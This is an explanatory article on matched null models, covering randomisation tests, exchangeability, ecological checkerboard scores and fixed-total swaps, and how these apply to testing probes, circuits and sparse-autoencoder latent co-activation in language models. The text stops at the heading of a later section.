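# Matched Null Models from Neuroscience and Ecology in Neural Network Interpretability

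## What a matched null model is

Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside neural networks, including the large language models behind chatbots. A typical finding is that some part of a network represents the sentiment of a sentence, or that a few components carry out a grammatical task. But many interpretability methods also return plausible explanations for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A researcher with a good result therefore needs to know how good the result would have been if the network lacked the structure they claim to have found.

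A null model is a procedure that generates data, or whole systems, without the effect under test. A matched null model (matched null for short) keeps specified properties of the original, such as how often each neuron fires or how many islands each species lives on, and randomises the rest. Ecologists had been using null models for more than 80 years when *Statistical challenges in null model analysis* (Gotelli and Ulrich, 2012) appeared. Neuroscientists also use them, often as surrogate data, which are copies of a recording altered to destroy one kind of structure in it.

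### A dead salmon and an untrained network

Brain imaging has a famous example of a method detecting an effect that wasn't there. In *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon into an MRI scanner and showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations. They asked it, as they later asked human volunteers, which emotion the person in each photo must have been feeling. Then they compared the signal during the photos with the signal during rest, separately at every voxel (a small block of the image), and kept the voxels with a p-value below 0.001. These included a cluster of 81 cubic millimetres in the salmon's brain cavity and a smaller region in its spinal column.

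A typical scan has 130,000 voxels, and about 130 of them would pass that threshold by chance. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no voxels passed, even at much looser thresholds. About a quarter of the comparable 2008 articles in the journal *NeuroImage* reported no correction. The salmon study won an Ig Nobel prize and, according to Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience*, changed how researchers think about corrections in brain imaging.

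The fish was a crude null model, a subject that certainly lacked the effect and went through the same analysis as human subjects. But it was badly matched. A dead salmon differs from a living person in nearly every respect, including blood flow and movement, so a result that appears in people but not in the salmon could still have little to do with social thinking.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, produced an equivalent result for language models. They gave random weights to BERT, a small language model widely used in research, and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. Several of the main axes along which its internal states varied correlated with whether a review was positive or negative, and a simple classifier could predict the sentiment from those states with some success. The information comes from the input, and some of it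 survives because a random network still turns different words into different numbers. A review containing "dreadful" therefore produces different internal states from one containing "wonderful".

### What interpretability researchers look for

Most of the models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, that every layer reads and adds to. Layers pass information to one another through this vector, so interpretability researchers often study it. Activations are the numbers a network computes on a given input, in the residual stream or elsewhere.

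A feature is a property of the input that researchers think a network represents, such as the text being in French or a review being hostile. They often look for a direction in the activations that represents the feature. The further the activation vector extends along that direction, the more strongly the feature is supposed to be present.

Researchers don't start with a list of a model's features. One way to get candidates is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that reconstructs the model's activations from a few active units out of a large dictionary. Each unit is called a latent. To find out whether a latent corresponds to a feature, a person or a language model has to examine the texts on which it is active and work out what they have in common. Both are good at finding similarities, so they may find one even when the latent doesn't correspond to a feature.

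With a probe, the researcher picks a property beforehand, labels some texts for it, and trains a simple classifier to read it from the activations. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but testing whether the network uses it requires an intervention. The simplest is ablation, in which the researcher removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting it to zero, and observes how the output changes.

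A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that a researcher claims carries out a task. Researchers usually test this claim by ablating everything outside the circuit and measuring faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour on the task.

### The randomisation test

Suppose two latents of an SAE are often active on the same tokens, and a researcher suspects a connection. In a text of 10,000 tokens, one latent is active on 1,000, the other on 1,200, and both on 144. The researcher can use a randomisation test to check whether 144 is more than would be expected by chance.

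1. Choose a test statistic, a single number that the researcher computes in the same way on the original and on every null sample. Here it is the count of shared tokens.
2. Make a surrogate by shuffling the second latent's activations over the 10,000 positions. The latent is still active on 1,200 tokens, but any tie to the first latent is gone.
3. Compute the statistic on the surrogate.
4. Repeat many times, and see where the original value falls among the surrogate values.

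Ecologists use the same procedure. *Research frontiers in null model analysis* (Gotelli, 2001) gives 1,000 or more null samples as typical.

Say the researcher makes 999 surrogates and 7 of them have 144 shared tokens or more. The Monte Carlo p-value is the share of samples, counting the original as one, whose statistic is at least as extreme as the observed one:

p = (1 + number of null values at least as extreme) / (B + 1)

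where B is the number of null samples. Here p = (1 + 7) / (999 + 1) = 0.008.

People often leave out the 1 added to the numerator and denominator and report 7/999. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) explains why this is a mistake. If there is no effect, the original comes from the same source as the surrogates, so it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks. The chance that it lands in the top eight is 8 in 1,000, which is what the formula gives, so 7/999 is too small. The difference is trivial here but matters more with few samples. With 20 null samples and a threshold of 0.05, the uncorrected formula gives a false alarm 2 times in 21, nearly twice as often as it should.

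Calculating a p-value as the fraction of shuffles at least as extreme as the observed result can also give zero, which no finite number of shuffles could justify. Phipson and Smyth describe a study of 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles for each. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 will get a p-value of exactly zero. Correcting for multiple testing won't remove these false positives, because multiplying zero by any number still gives zero. The same problem arises when testing every latent of a large SAE.

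With the formula done properly, p cannot fall below 1/(B + 1), so two results that both beat every null sample get the same p-value, however different they are. For this reason researchers also report a standardised effect size:

effect size = (observed statistic − null mean) / null standard deviation

In the example, the surrogates share 120 tokens on average, with a standard deviation of about 9.75, so the effect size is (144 − 120) / 9.75, or about 2.5. Because the effect size is measured in standard deviations of the null samples, a difference too small to matter will produce an enormous effect size if those samples hardly vary, so the raw difference should be reported too.

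In a statistical test, a Type I error is finding an effect that is absent, and a Type II error is missing one that is present. Calling a result significant only when p is at most 0.05 is supposed to limit the Type I error rate to 5 per cent.

### Exchangeability

That guarantee assumes only that the original and the null samples are exchangeable if the null hypothesis is true, but this assumption is easy to break without noticing. Samples are exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same whatever order they come in, so nobody could tell from the numbers which one was the original. *Sequential Monte-Carlo testing by betting* (2024) notes that the generated datasets are always exchangeable among themselves, because the same procedure made them all. The original is exchangeable with them if the null hypothesis is true but not if it is false, and the test looks for that difference.

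The original may differ from its surrogates for some other reason, however. Suppose each of the two latents is active in long bursts, as a latent for French text would be. Even if the latents are unrelated, they may share many tokens or none, depending on where their bursts fall. Shuffling breaks up the bursts, so the latents share about 120 tokens in every surrogate. The original then differs from its surrogates because only the original has bursts, and the p-value of 0.008 is almost no evidence of a connection between the latents.

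A more cautious shuffle is the obvious repair, but it can also make the test invalid. Ramdas, Barber and colleagues (2022) show this in *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions* with four random numbers, using the sum of the first two as the test statistic. The test allows three arrangements: the original, and two that swap the first pair with the second in different ways. Both swaps give the sum of the last two numbers. Half the time, the first pair has the larger sum, so the original has the largest statistic of the three and gets a p-value of 1/3. A valid test would produce a p-value that low at most a third of the time.

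The same thing has happened in practice with "balanced permutations", a scheme for testing whether a treatment works. It allows only shuffles in which half of the new treatment group comes from the old treatment group and half from the old control group. The scheme yields too many false positives, especially at strict thresholds, even though it sounds like careful matching.

Ramdas and colleagues show that the ordinary p-value formula holds if the allowed shuffles form a closed set (applying any two in sequence gives a shuffle that is also in the set) and the researcher draws from the set with equal probability. For other sets, they offer a correction that first undoes one randomly chosen shuffle, so that the original data no longer has a special place as the starting point. This matters for matched nulls because they all restrict the shuffling in some way.

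### What a null keeps and what it destroys

A null hypothesis in this sense is that the data are random with respect to the mechanism under test, not random in every way. The null model may contain as much other structure as the researcher can justify. Gotelli had to repeat both points to ecologists. A null model is defined by which properties of the data it keeps and which it destroys, so changing either may change the conclusion drawn from the same data.

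Ecologists, for example, call a table of species and islands "nested" if the species on species-poor islands are a subset of those on species-rich ones. Some have taken nestedness as evidence that species died out in a regular order. Gotelli and Ulrich compare two ways of testing for it. If the null model places species on islands at random, with no constraints, most real tables are significantly nested. If it preserves the number of islands each species occupies and the number of species on each island, only about 10 per cent are. Common species and species-rich islands are therefore enough to produce most of the pattern without orderly extinction.

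Each added constraint leaves less room for the null samples to differ from the original, which makes Type II errors more likely. Some ecologists also object that heavy matching is circular. If competition between species affects how many islands each one occupies, then a null that keeps those totals already contains part of the effect of competition, and the test will miss it. Gotelli and Ulrich accept the trade-off and prefer to guard against Type I errors, partly because ecological data are mostly observational. That argument is weaker for neural networks, where a researcher can intervene at will, but the circularity objection applies to them just as much.

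*How null-model constraints affect statistical validation in projected bipartite networks* (2026) concludes that null models differ in their statistical assumptions, not just in their randomisation algorithms.

A test on a language model can also give different results under two nulls. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a misleading cue, a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. The cue strongly affected the answers. To test whether the model used the cue again when it later explained its choice, Eftekharizadeh found a direction in the residual stream of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, from which the cue could be recovered almost perfectly. Eftekharizadeh then erased this direction and measured how much the model's next-token predictions changed at the start of the explanation.

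Erasing the direction moved them by only 0.28 per cent of the shift that really changing the cue would cause. This was still clearly more than the effect of erasing random directions drawn to match the covariance of the activations. As a stricter null, Eftekharizadeh scrambled the cue labels, fitted a new direction with the same procedure, and erased that one. This reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect, so most of what looked like the influence of the cue came from the fitting procedure.

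The comparison is imperfect because scrambling the labels also changed which pairs of answer options appeared together in the fit, and because the covariance-matched random directions removed about 1.9 times as much of the activation as the cue direction did. The larger removal would tend to make the random directions look stronger, so it cannot explain why the cue direction outperformed them. The scrambled directions removed about as much as the cue direction, so the comparison with them is more trustworthy.

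### The recipe in "The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability"

Méloux and colleagues turned these ideas into a general procedure for interpretability in a paper first released in December 2025. A researcher runs the method on the trained network and computes a test statistic for how well the explanation fits, such as the accuracy of a probe or the faithfulness of a circuit. The researcher then generates null networks that keep the architecture but disrupt the computation the explanation is about, reruns the whole method from scratch on each one, and computes p with the formula above. Rerunning matters because a flexible method will find the best available explanation in every network, so a fair test compares the best explanation from the trained network with the best from each null network.

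They suggest five families of null. The families keep quite different things.

| Null | Keeps | Destroys |
|---|---|---|
| All weights randomised | Architecture and input text | Everything the network learned |
| Some blocks reinitialised | Learned weights everywhere else, for instance in the token embeddings | What those blocks learned |
| Activations rotated at random | Distances and angles between activations | Alignment with particular neurons and with later layers |
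| Partly trained checkpoint | What the network learned early on | What it learned later |
| Labels shuffled | The network and its activations | The link between activations and labels |

A poor choice from this list can make a test useless. For example, rotated activations are an uninformative null for a linear probe, because the probe can learn the rotated direction and generally does just as well on them as on the originals.

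Méloux and colleagues tried the test on three probing tasks, with 100 null networks for each. For sentiment, they trained probes on every layer of BERT using 1,000 film reviews. Every layer of the trained model beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from BERT with random weights, so the conclusion depends on which null is used. Effect size did rise in the later layers, so they may contain a weak learned signal that the test was not sensitive enough to detect.

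For parts of speech, by contrast, only the middle layers beat the random networks, and by much less than they beat a simple baseline. Much grammatical information is already present in the token embeddings (the vectors that stand for each token before the first layer) and remains after passing through random layers, so the other layers can contain this information without beating the random networks. The matched null isolates how much the trained layers add.

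The last task revisited an earlier finding that a probe can read a place's latitude and longitude from a model's activations when the model processes the place's name. Some people took this as a sign of a "world model". Méloux and colleagues repeated the test on Pythia-160m, another small language model, and randomised its layers while keeping its trained embeddings. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variance in location. Random layers lowered this to about 38 per cent by the end of the network, and the trained layers did slightly better, with an effect size of about 25 in the final layers. The random networks must have varied very little among themselves for a modest gain to produce such a large effect size.

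The circularity objection from ecology also applies here. The model learned its embeddings in training, so this null contains any geographic information they hold. The test shows that the layers add something to the embeddings, but it doesn't test whether the model as a whole learned where places are.

Méloux and colleagues call beating a random network "a very low bar", and most of their paper argues for a stricter standard. They want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, like the estimated effect of a drug. This means stating in advance which questions about the network the explanation should answer, which explanations are being considered, and how to measure error. An interpretability method is then an estimator that produces a best guess from a finite set of measurements, and that guess should come with a margin of uncertainty. The paper exempts exploratory work,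 whose purpose is to generate hypotheses.

On this view, the deepest problem is identifiability, or whether unlimited data would be enough to single out one explanation. In the toy example, an input X is 0 or 1, and two internal nodes, A and B, each copy it. The output is 1 if either node is 1. Ablating either node leaves the output correct because the other still copies X. The explanations "the circuit is A", "the circuit is B" and "the circuit is both" are therefore all perfectly faithful, and preferring smaller circuits does not help choose between the first two.

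An extra intervention can distinguish between the circuit with only A, the circuit with only B, and the circuit with both. Forcing A to 1 while the input is 0 makes the real network output 1, which the circuit with only B gets wrong. Forcing B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, leaving the circuit with both nodes. No null model would have distinguished them, because all three circuits would outperform a random network equally well.

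## Species tables with fixed totals, and features that fire together

Ecologists have argued for fifty years about how to interpret which species live on the same islands, and latents that fire on the same tokens pose much the same problem. Two species that never share an island may be keeping each other out, but an archipelago has so many pairs of species that some would never share an island just by chance.

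### Birds that never share an island

The dispute began in 1975, when Jared Diamond summarized more than a decade of fieldwork on the birds of New Guinea and the nearby Bismarck Archipelago. Gotelli, in *How Do Communities Come Together?*, gives the example of Diamond's fruit-eating pigeons, certain pairs of which never lived on the same island. Diamond called this a checkerboard distribution and attributed it to competition for limited resources. It became one of his "assembly rules". Another was that only certain combinations of related species exist in nature.

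In 1979 Edward Connor and Daniel Simberloff asked what such islands would look like without competition. They had a computer reassign species to islands at random, keeping the number of islands for each species and the number of species on each island the same. Many of Diamond's patterns also appeared in these random tables, so they concluded that nobody could infer his rules from the patterns. They could not test the Bismarck birds directly because Diamond had not published the full data.

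Diamond and Gilpin replied in 1982 that the analysis showed strongly non-random patterns in three of the four faunas, and that the method could not work on the fourth. They also objected that a statistic covering every pair of birds can hide the few pairs that compete, since a pigeon competes with other pigeons, not with owls. Gotelli and Ulrich still list this "dilution effect" among the objections to null models.

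Another complaint was that the method could not detect even a perfect checkerboard. In the smallest case, there are two species and two islands, with one species on each island. The only other table with the same totals swaps the two species, which is also a checkerboard, so no test that holds the totals fixed could show that the original is unusual.

### A score for pairs of species

These arguments all concern a presence–absence table, which has a row for each species, a column for each site, and a 1 wherever the species occurs. *Null Model Analysis of Species Co-occurrence Patterns* (Gotelli, 2000) gives a small invented example.

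| | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 | Site 4 | Site 5 | Site 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Species B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Species C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Species D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Species E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

To measure how far two species avoid each other, ecologists often use a score that Stone and Roberts proposed in 1990:

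pair score = (Si − Q)(Sk − Q)

Si and Sk are the two species' row totals, and Q is the number of sites they share. Species A and E each occur at three sites and share two, so they score (3 − 2)(3 − 2) = 1. Species C occurs at two sites and shares none with A, so A and C score (3 − 0)(2 − 0) = 6.

The first bracket counts the sites that have only the first species, and the second counts those that have only the other. Their product is the number of ways to pick one site of each kind, each of which forms a two-by-two checkerboard of species and sites. The average of this product over all pairs of species in the table is the checkerboard score, or C-score. Here the products for the ten pairs add up to 17, so the C-score is 1.7. That number means little by itself, because two common species can reach a much higher score than two rare ones.

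### Swaps that keep both totals

Shuffling a row keeps the species' total but changes the totals of the sites. The usual way to keep both is to swap the corners of a miniature checkerboard. Species A occurs at site 1 but not at site 5, and C occurs at site 5 but not at site 1. Let them change places, so that A is at sites 2, 4 and 5, and C is at sites 1 and 6. Every species still has the same number of sites, and every site the same number of species. But A now shares one site with E instead of two, and C shares one with E instead of none. The C-score falls from 1.7 to 1.6. (When researchers do the same to the connections of a graph, they call it edge rewiring.)

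Gotelli made 1,000 swaps to get well away from the original table, then kept the table after each further swap as a null sample. This can be slow, because most choices of two species and two sites don't form a checkerboard. One table of Darwin's finches has 13 species and 17 islands, so there are 10,608 ways to choose two species and two islands. Only about 3 per cent of them allow a swap, according to *A Fast MCMC for the Uniform Sampling of Binary Matrices* (2019).

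A quicker method, Curveball, makes many swaps at once. It picks two species, sets aside the sites they share, and pools the sites where only one of them occurs. It then randomly redistributes the pooled sites so that each species keeps the same number of sites. *fastball* (2021) presents a faster algorithm for the same job. Gotelli and Ulrich warn that some reasonable methods of keeping the totals fixed do not sample the possible tables evenly.

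Fixed column totals also fix the total amount of sharing, because a site with T species always contributes T(T − 1)/2 pairs that occur together. In the example, site 1 contributes one pair and site 2 contributes six, so the values of Q over all ten pairs add up to 7, however many swaps are made. A null that fixes both row and column totals therefore can't test whether species share few sites overall, only how the sharing is spread among the pairs.

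### Nine null models on trial

Connor and Simberloff's null was one of several possibilities. A null can keep the species' totals exactly, place species with probabilities in proportion to those totals, or treat all species as equally common. The same three choices exist for sites, which makes nine null models. Gotelli tried each of them with four statistics:

- the C-score
- the number of pairs that never meet
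- the number of different combinations of species found at the sites
- the variance ratio, which is the variance in the number of species per site divided by the sum of the variances of the individual species

To measure each test's false-positive rate, Gotelli made tables in which species did not affect one another. He started from a real table of 17 finch species on 19 West Indian islands, with 55 occurrences, and randomized it in four ways. One method scattered all 55 occurrences over the whole table. The other three shuffled each species' occurrences separately among the islands. Of these, one made all islands equally likely, one weighted them by their number of species, and one weighted them by the logarithm of their area.

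Each recipe produced 100 tables, and every test used 1,000 randomisations. Gotelli counted a result as a rejection if it fell in the most extreme 5 per cent at either end, so a sound test should reject about 10 per cent of the tables. The rejection rates with the C-score were as follows.

| | Sites equally likely | Sites in proportion to totals | Site totals fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species equally likely | 76% | 73% | 77% |
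| Species in proportion to totals | 73% | 56% | 76% |
| Species totals fixed | 8% | 27% | 10% |

Only the bottom row is tolerable. A test whose null does not hold the species' totals fixed will usually find "structure" in tables where species occur independently of each other.

The choice of null model can reverse the conclusion. The real finches have a C-score of 3.79. Randomized tables that keep both totals average 2.75, and fewer than 1 in 1,000 score as high as the finches, so the finches appear to avoid each other. Fully scrambled tables average 7.21, and by that standard the same finches share islands far more than expected.

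Gotelli also checked whether a null with fixed totals could still detect avoidance. Diamond and Gilpin had published a table of 20 species and 20 sites, in which 100 of the 190 species pairs never occur together, as an example of what a good test should detect. Nearly every null and statistic detected it, so the problem with the two-by-two checkerboard does not carry over to larger tables. Gotelli then gradually scrambled the table. With both totals fixed, the C-score stayed significant until about half the cells had moved. The number of pairs that never occur together and the number of species combinations lost significance much sooner, since a single stray occurrence can break a perfect checkerboard.

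He advised fixing both the species totals and the site totals for lists of species from islands, which differ in size and quality. For standardised samples from uniform habitat, such as ants from identical traps in a field, he preferred to fix only the species totals and treat every site as equally likely to hold a given species.

### Ninety-six tables

Most of the dispute had rested on a few tables of island birds. Gotelli and McCabe (2002), in *Species Co-occurrence*, collected 96 tables from published work, covering plants and many kinds of animal at sites ranging from quarter-metre plots to large islands. Most of the people who gathered the data had not been studying competition, so they probably had not picked places where it was strong.

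With both totals fixed, the average standardised effect size of the C-score was 2.63. There were also more species pairs that never occurred together than expected (effect size 1.25), and fewer species combinations (−0.63). All three differences were in the direction Diamond's rules predict. The C-score effect was larger for birds, mammals and plants than for most cold-blooded animals, with ants as the exception.

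Gotelli and McCabe wrote that this settled the controversy over the pattern, though not over its cause. Two species may live apart because they need different habitats, which produces a "habitat checkerboard". They may also have evolved in different places and never spread far enough to meet. A presence–absence table can't separate these explanations from competition.

### What a high score means

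The C-score is meant to detect species that avoid each other, but it can also be significantly high when species occur together. In *Pattern detection in null model analysis*, Ulrich and Gotelli (2013) built tables from pairs of species that avoid each other and tables from pairs that occur together. In one set of 50-by-50 tables, with both totals fixed, the C-score was significantly high in 75 of 100 tables built from avoiding pairs and 89 of 100 built from co-occurring pairs.

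This follows from the fixed totals. Suppose every species occupies S sites. A pair that shares Q sites then scores (S − Q)², or S² − 2SQ + Q². Since the values of Q always add up to the same number, the first two terms have the same sum in every null table, and only the sum of Q² can change. That sum is large when some pairs share many sites and others share few. If a few species cluster together, other pairs must share fewer sites, and the C-score goes up whichever group the ecologist had in mind.

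Real tables show the same ambiguity. Ulrich and Gotelli tested 471 of them, and 65 came out as both segregated and aggregated. Different measures of nestedness can also conflict. Gotelli and Ulrich give a table of ten species and six sites that, under the same null, is nested by one popular measure, random by another, and significantly anti-nested by a third.

Ulrich and Gotelli recommend looking at individual pairs of species. In an earlier pairwise analysis of a large collection of real tables, they found about four times as many segregated pairs as aggregated ones. So the 2002 conclusion probably holds for many of those communities, but it needs support from the pairwise result.

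In *Guild Structure in Coral Reef Fishes*, Um, Turnbull and colleagues (2026) surveyed 17 small reefs and computed C-scores with both totals fixed. They did this separately for groups of fish with similar diets, which is a sensible answer to the dilution effect. Plankton-eaters had an effect size of 5.45. Um and colleagues take the positive sign to mean that these fish occur together more than expected, and conclude that competition does not keep them apart. But by their formula, a positive sign means more miniature checkerboards than expected, which Gotelli and McCabe read as avoidance. The fish may still cluster, since clustering also raises the score, but this result cannot establish that they do.

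### Problems with the benchmark

Molina and Stone (2019), in *Difficulties in benchmarking ecological null models*, object to how Gotelli and Ulrich choose among nulls. Their main target is a later study of 14 null models, but they apply the criticism to the original nine as well. A null model rejects its own samples at the chosen rate by definition. If it rejects tables produced by another recipe, the rejection is correct, because the recipes differ. Calling that a Type I error assumes that the other recipe correctly describes a community without interactions. If ecologists knew that, they could use that recipe as their null and would not need to compare candidates.

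The comparison also favours whichever null most resembles the method used to generate the test tables. Three of Gotelli's four methods shuffled each species separately, so those test tables had exactly the finches' row totals, and nulls that fix row totals were likely to do well on them. This doesn't make the advice wrong. Species differ in how common they are for reasons unrelated to competition, and that supports the advice more than the error rates do.

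Molina and Stone recommend that researchers choose a null model based on what they know of the system, then gradually violate the model's assumptions to see how soon the test starts giving wrong results.

### The Narcissus effect

Researchers also need knowledge of the system to answer the objection that the test is circular because the totals may already reflect the effect being tested. Colwell and Winkler named this problem the Narcissus effect in 1984.

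Suppose one species lives on 10 of 20 islands and has driven a weaker rival from all but 2 of the others. A null model that keeps the rival's total places it on 2 islands at random, and in (10 × 9)/(20 × 19), or 24 per cent, of the samples it shares no island with the stronger species. The lack of overlap is therefore weak evidence of competition. If the rival still lived on all 10 of the other islands, the same lack of overlap would be overwhelming evidence. The test therefore becomes weaker as competition drives the rival from more islands.

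Gotelli replied that the test still detected patterns in the scrambled checkerboard with totals fixed. That is true, but the pattern in that table was in how the species were arranged, not in how common they were, so the result provides little evidence about cases like the rival's.

### From islands to tokens

An SAE produces a table of the same form. Each row is a latent, each column is a token, and a 1 marks where the latent is active. A row total gives the latent's firing rate, and a column total gives the number of latents active on that token. The swap doesn't require the rows to be species. *Pattern detection in bipartite networks* (Neal, Cadieux and colleagues, 2023) describes the same kind of null, which several fields invented independently, for legislators and the bills they sponsor, countries and their exports, and genes and tissue samples.

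*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) points out that latents that fire everywhere dominate raw counts of co-activation, so firing rates need to be in the null. Fixing the totals keeps these latents from dominating, because a latent that is active on every token stays that way in every null table, and its pair score with any other latent is zero.

Column totals can matter just as much in SAEs where the number of active latents varies from token to token. Take again the two latents that are active on 1,000 and 1,200 of 10,000 tokens, and that share 144. Shuffling one of them gave an average of 120 shared tokens, so 144 looked high. Now suppose half of the tokens activate four times as many latents as the other half, and that these two follow the general pattern. The first latent has 800 of its tokens in the busy half and the second has 960. Unrelated latents would then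 share about

(800 × 960)/5,000 + (200 × 240)/5,000 = 163

tokens, and 144 is too few instead of too many. A null that keeps column totals takes account of the busy tokens, while a simple shuffle spreads the latent evenly over all of them.

The habitat checkerboard has a counterpart among SAE latents too. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) found that about a quarter of latents in one SAE formed a cluster whose members each responded to fewer than 100 different vocabulary tokens. If one latent fires only on a few verbs and another only on a few place names, they will never share a token, for reasons unrelated to competition. *Non-Uniform Sampling of Fixed Margin Binary Matrices* (2020) offers one remedy, a method that keeps both totals but gives every cell a weight, so that trades into unlikely cells often fail. A researcher could give a latent low weight on words where it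 rarely fires.

### Why a TopK SAE makes latents compete

Many SAEs fix the column totals by design. A TopK SAE computes a value for every latent on each token, keeps the k largest, and sets the rest to zero. Suppose k is 2 and three latents have values of 5, 4 and 3. The third is set to zero. On another token, where the other two have values of 2 and 1, the third would stay active with the same value of 3. Whether a latent fires therefore depends on the other latents' values as well as its own, much as a bird species' presence on a crowded island depends on its competitors.

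This forces latents apart on average even if the features behind them are unrelated. Let x be 1 for a latent that is active on a token and 0 otherwise. The x values of all n latents add up to k on every token. A sum that never changes has zero variance, and the variance of a sum is the sum of the separate variances plus twice the sum of the covariances between pairs. Therefore

sum of covariances over all pairs = −½ × sum of variances

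The variances are positive, so the covariances must be negative on balance.

The effect on a single pair is small. If all latents fire equally often and the k active ones are otherwise random, the number of tokens two latents share is lower than independence predicts by a fraction of about 1/k, or 3 per cent when k = 32. But SAE researchers can run a model on enough text to make even this small difference look significant. Where independence predicts 10,000 shared tokens, the pair would share about 9,690. The standard deviation of such a count is about 100 for latents that rarely fire, so a null that fixed only firing rates would put this ordinary pair 3 standard deviations below chance. A null that also fixes the number of active latents per token at k removes this bias.

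The variance ratio is the most misleading measure here. Gotelli notes that it falls to zero when every site has the same number of species, which an ecologist could take as a sign that competition limits how many species can coexist. A TopK SAE fixes the number of active features per token, so the ratio is zero for any text and any model.

In one variation on the design, the SAE in *Beyond Task Success* (2026) removes negative values after choosing the top k, so a token can have fewer than k active latents. Other SAEs use BatchTopK, which picks the largest values over a whole batch of tokens. Whether a latent fires on one token then depends on the other tokens in the batch, as *MetaSAEs* (2026) explains, so the same text can produce different tables on different runs.

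A feature may also be weakly present where any of these tables records a zero, just as a short survey can miss a rare bird. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) measured how long latents stay active across consecutive tokens. For a typical latent, 5 to 11 per cent of runs of activity were followed by exactly one inactive token before the latent became active again. Some of those gaps could come from the SAE's cut-off rather than a change in what the model represents.

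### What studies of co-activation compare with

Studies of latents that fire together have used several kinds of comparison, and some have used none. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) looked for families of related latents, in which a general parent fires along with each of its more specific children. It divided the co-occurrence counts by firing frequency, kept pairs above a threshold, and compared co-occurrence inside families with co-occurrence outside them. Because the method puts latents in a family when they co-occur, it would find a difference between inside and outside even in a random table. Only a null table that went through the same search could show how big a difference to expect by chance.

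*The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) sorted latents into "lobes" that tend to fire together. Of the measures it tried, the phi coefficient (the correlation between two yes-or-no variables) gave lobes that best matched the latents' positions in activation space. A classifier predicted each latent's lobe from its direction, and for comparison the researchers gave the latents random directions. This is a good control for the claim that latents with related directions fire together. But it doesn't randomize the firing table, so it can't show whether the lobes are stronger than firing rates and busy tokens alone would produce.

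A summary of the whole table can mislead in a similar way. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) computes the effective rank of the co-activation matrix, which is high when activity is spread over many combinations of latents and low when a few dominate. The effective rank is e raised to the entropy of the matrix's eigenvalues, after they are scaled to sum to 1. If two latents never fire together and are equally active, the scaled eigenvalues are 0.5 and 0.5 and the effective rank is 2. If one of them accounts for nine-tenths of the activity, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1 and the effective rank is 1.38. The drop comes entirely from the row totals, because the latents never fire together in either case.

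*MetaSAEs* compares two SAEs, one trained with an added penalty meant to make latents less decomposable and one trained without it. Their average firing rates are identical by construction and the spread of rates is similar, so firing rates alone are unlikely to explain a difference in co-occurrence. This makes the comparison suitable for a claim about the training method, but it doesn't establish how much co-occurrence either SAE would have by chance.

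*Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents* (2026) makes the clearest call for a matched null. It trained an SAE on messages between AI agents doing nine tasks. For each pair of tasks, it divided the number of latents active in both by the number active in either. The average was 0.906, but this may not indicate a shared code, because only 50 of the 4,096 latents ever fired. If each task used 47 or 48 of those 50, sets drawn at random would also overlap by about 0.9. The paper says that the overlap may be inflated and that size-matched null models are needed.

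None of these comparisons keeps both the latents' firing rates and the number of active latents per token. Fixing both totals is therefore still a proposal, with no results yet on language models.

### How the test could work

A researcher first has to decide which latents to put in the table. Diamond and Gilpin's point about pigeons and owls suggests testing a small group, such as the latents for French text. It is better to do this by randomising the table of the whole dictionary and then computing the statistic on the French latents alone. If the researcher instead extracts the French rows and fixes the totals of that smaller table, the test will miss the pattern it is meant to detect. Latents that all fire on French tokens give those tokens high column totals, and the null model preserves those totals. This is the Narcissus effect, caused here by the researcher's choice of rows.

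The statistic should be the number of tokens a given pair shares, since a high C-score for the whole table could mean clustering or avoidance. Testing every pair is hard, though, because an SAE with 16,384 latents has 134 million of them. The simplest correction for that many tests divides 0.05 by their number, and a Monte Carlo p-value that small would take about 2.7 billion null tables. Researchers could instead name a few pairs in advance, or use effect sizes to choose pairs and then check them on fresh text.

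Researchers should try the test on data with known answers before relying on it. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides artificial data with 16,384 known features, whose basic firing probabilities range from 0.0005 to 0.4. A researcher could gradually add ties between chosen features and record when the test begins to detect them. A trial with long bursts of activity but no ties would also be useful, because swaps break up bursts just as shuffling does. As in Molina and Stone, the aim would be to learn which violations the test can tolerate, rather than to choose a best null.

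No such test can detect some ties between features, because of how SAEs learn. In experiments on artificial data, *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) found that an SAE recovered features only when their co-occurrence stayed below a critical level. Two features that nearly always appear together may never get separate latents. Two latents that could represent the same feature may also compete during training until one stops firing, which leaves a row of zeros that the test can't use.

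Ecologists can rarely remove a species from an archipelago to see where its rivals would spread, but interpretability researchers can run a similar test on a TopK SAE because the values from before the cut are still available. *MetaSAEs* gives each latent a fixed threshold, set on 5 million tokens, so that it fires about as often as before but independently of the rest of the batch. Applied to a TopK SAE, the same step would keep the row totals roughly as they were and let the column totals vary. If two latents fire together less often than expected in the original table but not in the new one, the limit of k was the cause. If the pattern remains in the new table, the explanation must lie in the text, the model or the SAE's training.

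## Shifted spike times, and surrogates that change under preprocessing

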